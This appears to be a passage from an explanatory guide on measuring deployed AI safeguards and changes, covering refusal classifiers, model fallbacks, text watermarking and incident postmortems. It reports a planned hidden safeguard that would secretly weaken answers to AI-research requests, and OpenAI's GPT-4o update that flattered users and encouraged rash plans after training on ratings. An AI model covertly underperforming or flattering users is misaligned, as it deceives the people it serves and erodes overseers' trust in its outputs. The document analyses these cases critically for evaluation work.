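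The 0.38-point figure is also rough, since it amounts to a net 19 conversations. Its margin of error would be about ±0.17 points if the classifiers only added refusals to a fixed set of drafts, and wider if the team generated new answers with the classifiers on.

### The second generation of Constitutional Classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a successor silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones. A probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision on the two scores combined.

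The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system flagged 0.05%. A tester who counted all the forwarded traffic as blocked answers would overstate the filter's effect by a factor of about 110.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the new system look almost eight times better. But the earlier figure was a rise in refusals, so it left out requests that the model would have refused anyway. The new figure counts every flag, including flags on drafts that were already refusals. The two systems also had different subjects and thresholds. A fairer comparison comes from the team's own results for four designs:

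| Design | Refusals on production traffic | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, both using separate classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, starting with the probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By this comparison, the final system refuses about a third fewer requests than the earlier design. It refuses slightly more than the two designs in between but costs far less to run.

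The team had set the thresholds of the first two designs so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the same thresholds, they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A provider that tests a filter only on a public dataset can therefore misjudge how often it refuses its own users' requests by a factor of two or more, and two filters that seem equally strict on the dataset may differ in use.

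None of these rates separates mistakes from correct decisions, because even a perfect filter would flag an exchange if someone asked for help with a weapon. To estimate the mistakes, people have to read a random sample of the flagged exchanges.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. Both have the same weights, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards, so comparing them shows what those safeguards do without any difference in training.

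Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes to the most recent model in Anthropic's less capable Opus series (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal and a reason unless they have turned on fallback, according to Anthropic's support page. The same question can therefore get an answer in the app and a refusal through the programming interface, so a tester can't assume that results from one apply to the other.

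Anthropic said in its launch announcement that, in early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in those sessions. The fallback rate of fewer than 5% of sessions is hard to compare with the 0.05% in the Sonnet test, which is a share of exchanges. If every session had 20 responses and fallbacks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of responses.

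Fallbacks were much more common when requests were chosen to provoke them. In about 440 investigations with the safeguards on, Anthropic had another model try to draw Fable into misuse, and requests fell back to Opus in over half of the transcripts. Anthropic reported how often the classifiers acted per turn, per branch of a conversation and per investigation, so readers can use the rate they need.

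In these investigations, Fable seemed less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 with its own filters. This result applies to the product as a whole, since Opus wrote the answers after each fallback. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, because Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards in a larger audit that used a wider range of scenarios and a second investigating model. Any difference between the two sets of scores could reflect those changes as well as the safeguards.

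Ordinary capability tests give a cleaner comparison. Digital Applied (2026), a summary of the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable would have scored 20.9 points below Mythos if every fallback had turned a success into a failure, but it scored only slightly below. Either Opus completed many of the interrupted tasks, or Mythos failed at them too.

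The measured effect also depends on what replaces the blocked answer. In Anthropic's offensive cybersecurity tests, Fable made no progress when set to block, but performed about as well as Opus 4.8 with fallback on. A test in blocking mode shows how well the classifier covers the subject, while a test with fallback shows what help a user still gets.

### Changes to the filter after launch

Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release Fable for other uses while it refined the classifier. On 10 June, the day after launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Anyone who tests a live filter should record the date of every request, because the filter may change during the test.

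On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should see far fewer. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

An 85% cut in fallbacks can include correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so mistakes may have fallen by a different percentage. Suppose 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch involved requests the filter was meant to catch, and only 15 fallbacks remain after the cut. If the new filter still catches all 10 of those requests, mistaken fallbacks have dropped from 90 to 5, or by 94%. If it catches only 2, mistaken fallbacks have dropped from 90 to 13, or by 86%, and 8 requests that should have triggered the filter now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use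 requests, but readers can't confirm this from the 85% figure alone.

The model that answered flagged requests had also changed by August, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so a user who still triggered the filter may have lost less quality. A provider should report the number of fallbacks separately from the quality lost in each one, because either can improve while the other gets worse.

Policy changes can also lower the number of false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, says that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer of them. This is partly because the company now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to exploit them. A tester could measure how much of the improvement comes from better detection by running the old and new filters on the same requests and scoring both under a single policy.

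### Scoring refusals and fallbacks

Outside evaluators had to decide how to score questions that Fable didn't answer. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its index and counted Opus's answers as Fable's, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published one score that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Neither company could compare Fable with Mythos, because Mythos wasn't public.

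These choices can change a score substantially. Suppose Fable falls back to Opus on 20 of 100 questions. Fable gets 64 of the other 80 right, and Opus gets 12 of the 20 right.

| Treatment of the 20 flagged questions | Score | Whose experience it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the fallback answers | 76% | Someone using the app |
| Count them as failures | 64% | A developer who hasn't turned fallback on |
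| Leave them out | 80% | Someone who never asks about flagged subjects |

Leaving refusals out of a filter test can make the score misleading. If the filter tends to block hard questions, the remaining ones are easier, so blocking can raise the score.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a screening tool for gene-editing plans and examined whether language models could do part of its job. They asked three Claude models to judge each of 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless. Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the toxin stand-ins and 24 of the harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 declined 399 and 136.

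| Treatment of refusals | Opus 4.8: stand-ins caught | Opus 4.8: false alarms | Sonnet 5: stand-ins caught | Sonnet 5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 28.1% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Count them as "hazardous" | 83.0% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| Count them as "safe" | 6.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Ali and colleagues report the first two treatments, and the third follows from their counts. Depending on the treatment, Sonnet catches five-sixths of the stand-ins or almost none of them in the same 844 responses. Counting refusals as "hazardous" makes sense if the laboratory would stop work whenever the model declined, but it doesn't show that the model recognised anything. They describe a refusal as a policy response that goes along with hazard, and Sonnet also refused more than a third of the harmless sequences.

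The third model, Haiku 4.5, detected none of the stand-ins. It judged all 844 sequences, so its results don't depend on how refusals are counted.

The tester should also record why an answer is missing. Ali and colleagues counted refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately. In a smaller test, 65 of 200 responses from a DeepSeek model never arrived, so they can't show whether the model would have refused. Their records of an earlier run show that the provider's own usage filter, not the model, had blocked the requests to Opus. A log that records both the model's refusals and the filter's blocks as "no answer" can't be used to measure the filter's effect.

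### The safeguard that users would not have seen

Under Fable's original safeguard against helping to build frontier language models, Fable still answered the request but gave a weaker answer. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes the system card's first description of the safeguard. Anthropic planned to modify the prompt, steer the model's activations or apply a small amount of fine-tuning for requests about subjects such as training infrastructure and chip design. It expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, coming from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

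Together, those two shares imply a much larger effect on the organisations concerned. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of traffic, 3% of their requests would still have received one.

The safeguard also undercut the launch claim that Fable matched Mythos in the 95% of sessions without a fallback. Weakened answers involved no fallback, so a session full of weakened answers would have counted toward that 95%.

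Anthropic gave its reasons for making the safeguard invisible in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. This is plausible, but researchers who got a weakened answer by mistake wouldn't have known to complain, so Anthropic would have lost one of the main ways to find out if it had more false positives than it thought.

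Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade these requests openly, as it did for biology. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points to a conflict with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or be clear about where it is falling short. Anthropic had trained the model to follow that rule but planned to build a system around the model that would break it.

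Others objected to the restriction itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's research. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the safeguard would hold back work on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

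When Anthropic gave up the secrecy late on 10 June, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The reversal met Lambert's main demand, though Lambert wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop entirely.

### What a user could have detected

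When a fallback is visible, users know which requests triggered the filter. They can count the fallbacks, reword a harmless question that triggered one by mistake, or take the work elsewhere. But they still can't see what Fable would have written, so they can't tell how much they lost by getting the fallback instead.

A user couldn't have detected the invisible safeguard from a single answer. An organisation with many relevant tasks might have detected it, if it could check the results automatically. If the safeguard had cut the share of training-infrastructure tasks that Fable solved from 60% to 45%, about 170 tasks with the safeguard and 170 without would have been enough for a reliable test.

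It was hard to get results without the safeguard because Fable had it from its first day. Mythos might have served as a baseline, but only for a vetted partner, and only if Anthropic hadn't given it the same safeguard. A comparison with Opus 4.8 would have revealed the safeguard's effect only if Fable had become worse than the older model. If Fable had solved 45% of the tasks and Opus 40%, Fable would still have looked like the better choice. Poor results on AI research and good results elsewhere might have raised suspicion, but a model can be weaker at some subjects without any safeguard.

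In this case people knew from the system card what to look for. Forethought warns that a company could apply hidden changes to a particular group, political party or person, disclose nothing, and switch the changes on and off quickly. Outsiders would then have to guess the subject, the target and the date.

Anthropic could have measured the effect easily. For a sample of flagged requests, it could have generated one answer with the safeguard and one without, using the same random seed, and checked which answers worked. People could also have read the requests to see how many came from ordinary research. Publishing the results would have given readers some way to judge the claim of "minimal behavioral impact".

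Forethought proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter some users' answers, and that they publish "system specs" describing how the whole deployed product behaves, including its filters. An employee who saw the company break such a promise would have clear grounds to report it. Forethought considers this protection rather weak and expects third parties to take over the checking eventually.

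## Testing a change on live users

Running a filter silently shows which answers it would change, but not how people would react to the new ones. A provider can measure that with a randomised live test, usually called an A/B test. Software randomly assigns each user to the baseline or the changed system, and both groups use the product over the same days. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If the provider instead compared this week's users with last week's, a news story, a school holiday or another update could explain any difference.

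The provider then records what people do. Common measures are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, requests for a new answer, complaints, and whether someone comes back the next day. The shop could also record whether customers with broken headphones went on to claim a replacement.

In a live test, each person usually gets an answer from either the original system or the changed one, so the tester can only compare groups of users. Detecting the same change therefore takes more data than in an offline comparison, where both systems answer the same stored prompts and the tester can compare each pair of answers directly. But a live test covers the requests people actually send, and it includes effects that stored prompts leave out, such as users giving up because answers arrive too slowly.

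The provider can assign individual requests, rather than people, to the changed or unchanged system. This gives a larger sample, but one conversation can mix answers from both systems, and nobody uses the changed system long enough to form a habit. If the provider assigns people, it should treat people as the sample, as a tester treats prompts in an offline comparison.

Before the real test, the provider can give both groups the baseline. If their results differ by more than chance would produce, something is wrong with the assignment or the records. This is the live equivalent of measuring the noise floor.

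### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

Google DeepMind published the results of a live test of SynthID-Text, a watermark that readers can't see but that anyone with a secret key can detect in the choice of words. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the system draws a token from them. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call the method tournament sampling. One round has four steps:

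1. Combine the key with the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, each equally likely.
3. Draw two candidates from the model's next-token distribution. They can be the same token.
4. Write the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

Suppose the shop's assistant is about to describe the headphones as "faulty", with a probability of 0.7, or "worn", with a probability of 0.3.

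| Scores | Share of keys | When the assistant writes "worn" | Chance of "worn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worn" 1, "faulty" 0 | 25% | At least one candidate is "worn": 1 − 0.7² | 0.51 |
| Equal | 50% | As often as without the watermark | 0.30 |
| "worn" 0, "faulty" 1 | 25% | Both candidates are "worn": 0.3² | 0.09 |

The average over keys is 0.25 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.30, which is the model's own probability. But for half of all keys, the total variation (TV) at this position is 0.21. A tester who compared the two systems under one key would therefore find large per-token changes throughout a text and different individual answers, even though the distribution of answers averaged over all keys stays the same.

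This holds for a whole answer only if the system never uses the same seed twice in it. SynthID-Text therefore skips the watermark wherever the last four tokens repeat a sequence that already supplied a seed in that answer.

In most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds instead of one. Each round can move the chance of "worn" closer to 0 or 1, so by the end the key usually almost determines the choice. The drawback is that if the product keeps the same key, a second answer to the same question tends to repeat the first one's choices, because the same four tokens lead to the same scores.

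Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of variety between answers. In their supplement, quoted by Keyvan (2026) in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, they warn that it could lower the quality of a system that generates many answers and picks the best. Keyvan also describes a test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who asked a watermarked model five times about a trip to a coastal town. Four of the answers opened almost identically. Five answers are weak evidence, but the similarity is what one would expect from the method.

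Keyvan points out that people who repeat a question to see whether the answers agree will be misled, because the answers are no longer independent. A tester measuring a watermarked product's noise floor has the same problem, since two answers to the same prompt may agree partly because they were generated with the same watermark key.

No design can avoid this trade-off entirely. *TextSeal2* (2026) proves that a watermark that preserves the model's average probabilities can't provide more evidence per token than the randomness it removes. In OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, the key removes only a set share of that randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) that this watermark is harder to find in heavily edited text than one whose key determines every choice. They attribute this to textGrain's construction, because another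 scheme that removes equally little randomness stays detectable where textGrain doesn't.

### Twenty million Gemini responses

Google randomly sent some queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to the unwatermarked version. Dathathri and colleagues analysed nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

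Both rates are shares of all the ratings received. They should add up to 100%, so the differences should be the same size. Rounding could explain the mismatch, or reporting relative changes instead of percentage points could.

The paper reports that both differences fall well within the 95% confidence intervals, but its main text doesn't give the width of those intervals, which depends on how many responses users rated. If 70% of ratings are positive and users rated all 20 million responses, the margin of error would be about ±0.04 percentage points. If they rated only 1%, it would be about ±0.4 points. Even the wider interval would rule out a drop of half a point, so this is good evidence that the watermark barely affected average ratings, and stronger evidence than a report of "no significant difference" alone.

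Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with a smaller model, Gemma 7B-IT. Unlike Gemini's users, the raters saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side. They compared answers to 3,000 questions on coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not the analysis included ties.

### What ratings leave out

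Most people never press a rating button, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but it doesn't make the raters typical of either group. The change being tested can also affect who rates. If it makes the system worse and frustrated users close the window without pressing thumbs-down, the system's ratings can rise because those users' dissatisfaction isn't recorded.

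Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. If the thumbs-up rate falls by 10 percentage points for 1% of users, the overall rate falls by only 0.1 points, which could have been too small to detect in the Gemini test if few people rated their responses.

Users can also give the same satisfaction rating to two different answers, even when those answers lead to different decisions. In the headphones example, a customer might give a thumbs-up to a polite refusal that leaves out the warranty, because they don't know the other system would have mentioned it.

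In its two tests, Google also didn't have anyone rate how similar watermarked answers to the same question were, so the ratings couldn't show whether a second attempt was too much like the first. A live test could measure this by assigning each user, rather than each query, to watermarked or unwatermarked answers and recording how often users ask for a new answer several times in a row.

### A reader quiz and the watermarks now in use

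In September 2026, the software engineer Sean Goedecke tested whether readers could spot the SynthID-Text watermark. *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes his online quiz, which had ten questions. Each offered three answers written by Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of them watermarked, so someone who guessed would average 3.33 out of 10.

The first 278 people averaged 3.92, but the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always chose A scored 6. After Goedecke reshuffled the options, 73 people averaged 3.4, well within the range expected from guessing. In a later count of about 4,700 responses, the average was 3.44.

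With that many responses, a gap of 0.11 is too large to put down to chance. Goedecke suspects it came from visitors who still chose A every time, which would now score 4. About 16% of visitors would have had to do that to produce the gap. This is plausible because the surplus of sixes in the first round suggests that around one visitor in eight did so then.

Even if some readers noticed something, they picked the watermarked answer only about 34% of the time instead of 33%. All of them read the same ten sets of answers, so adding readers makes the result more precise for those ten watermarked texts but not for watermarked text in general. The quiz also can't show whether the watermark changed any answer's content, because readers couldn't know what the model would have written without it.

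Text watermarks have since become common because of European law. The EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, and services launched earlier had until 2 December to comply, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*. Citing Le Monde, Clubic reports that OpenAI turned on textGrain in ChatGPT in November. In OpenAI's tests, its detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages and about 80% of 200-token passages.

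Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including Claude Fable 5.2. Six older ones may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures and relies on Google's live test for further support. That test used a different model two years earlier. The mathematics applies to a new model if it samples in the same way, but the evidence about users' reactions may not. A study for the European Commission (2026) concluded that marking methods don't significantly lower text quality. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight watermarks on seven tasks and found that the trade-off between detection and quality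 varied by task, so an average could hide a loss on one of them.

How a company introduces a watermark affects whether anyone can measure its effect later. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, so there are no users without it to compare against. OpenAI watermarks text only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, but Europeans differ from other users in language and habits, so comparing regions wouldn't isolate the watermark's effect. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that developers can opt in through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets them compare answers to the same prompts with the watermark on and off.

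### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models. The faults were accidental, but they show that a real change in answers can get past a provider's tests.

One fault was in how the software selected tokens. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most likely ones. The approximation should have affected only tokens with very low probabilities, but a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most likely token. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in late August.

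In the first refund example, at temperature 1, dropping `lookup_order` would leave three tokens to sample from and raise the chance of an escalation from 20% to 56%. The TV at that step would be 0.637, but averaging it with thousands of unaffected positions would make the change look tiny.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The postmortem doesn't give the share of traffic affected by this bug, but it does for a second one, which sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The share was 0.8% of requests on 5 August and, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers, reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.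 Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The third bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers check samples, and deployed first to small "canary" groups. These checks didn't detect the problems users were reporting, which Anthropic attributes partly to the fact that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". This fits the experiments in which models corrected planted errors. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives full marks to a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it, but the user still has to read the mistake and wait for the correction. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude recovered, so readers can't tell how much these recoveries explain why the checks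 failed. Anthropic also blames noisy evaluations and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations.

Breaking results down by server could have made the routing fault much easier to find. If correctly routed requests succeed 70% of the time and misrouted ones 50%, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall success rate by 0.16 percentage points. To detect that drop reliably, a tester would need about 1.3 million requests from before the change and as many from after it. Comparing correctly routed requests with misrouted ones would take only about 90 of each, but the provider would have to record which server handled each request and think to compare the servers' results.

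After the incident, Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and added a test for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system and build better tools for investigating users' reports.

### An update that users liked in testing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests didn't stop the release.

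The offline tests, in areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. OpenAI then ran a live test with a small number of users and recorded their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

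None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. The live test measured whether people liked the answers, and many people like to hear that they are right. A user who gets enthusiastic support for a bad plan may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the plan months later, after the test has ended.

The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI believes may have strengthened the model's tendency to agree. OpenAI then used ratings to help decide whether to release the update. Once a model has been trained to earn good ratings, those ratings are weaker evidence that it has improved in other ways.

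OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a fault affecting even 0.1% of them would have affected half a million people.

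Testers could have caught the change offline by giving the old and new models several hundred messages in which someone describes a rash plan, and counting how often each model endorsed it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, and to block a release because of expert testers' concerns even when the live test looks good.

### Checks during and after a launch

A provider should break down live results by language, country, subject, device and the server that handled the request. It should define these groups by facts recorded before the intervention could affect them. For example, comparing only people who sent at least ten messages can mislead, because a worse model may drive away its unhappiest users before the tenth. A surprising result in one of many groups needs a correction for multiple tests or a second test on new data.

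People also need to read some of the answers. A random sample of 300 will probably include a problem that appears in 1% of answers, and reviewers are more likely to recognise it if they read the sample beside unlabelled baseline answers. For rarer problems, they should read extra answers from the groups with the worst results and from conversations that led to complaints. In OpenAI's case, the impressions of people who had spent time talking to the model were a better indication of the problem than the ratings were.

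Complaints can reveal changes that nobody thought to measure, but their number also depends on publicity. Anthropic saw more complaints online in August but had no clear way to connect them to particular updates. A complaint is more useful if the provider can match it to the model version, server and time of the request, and has the user's permission to read the conversation if necessary.

The provider can separate the effect of a change from the effect of publicity by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the baseline after launch. Suppose complaints rise from 20 to 50 per 10,000 users among people with the change, and from 20 to 25 in the comparison group. The change accounts for about 25 of the 30 extra complaints. It could account for more if people in the comparison group have read about the problem and begun to see it in their own answers.

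With a comparison group, the provider can also measure slow effects, such as people relying more on a model that agrees with them. Keeping the group costs money because the old system has to stay running. It is also unacceptable for some changes, since a company can't leave 1% of users without a safeguard against weapons or a watermark that the law requires. In those cases, the provider can still make a silent comparison by generating unfiltered or unwatermarked answers without delivering them.
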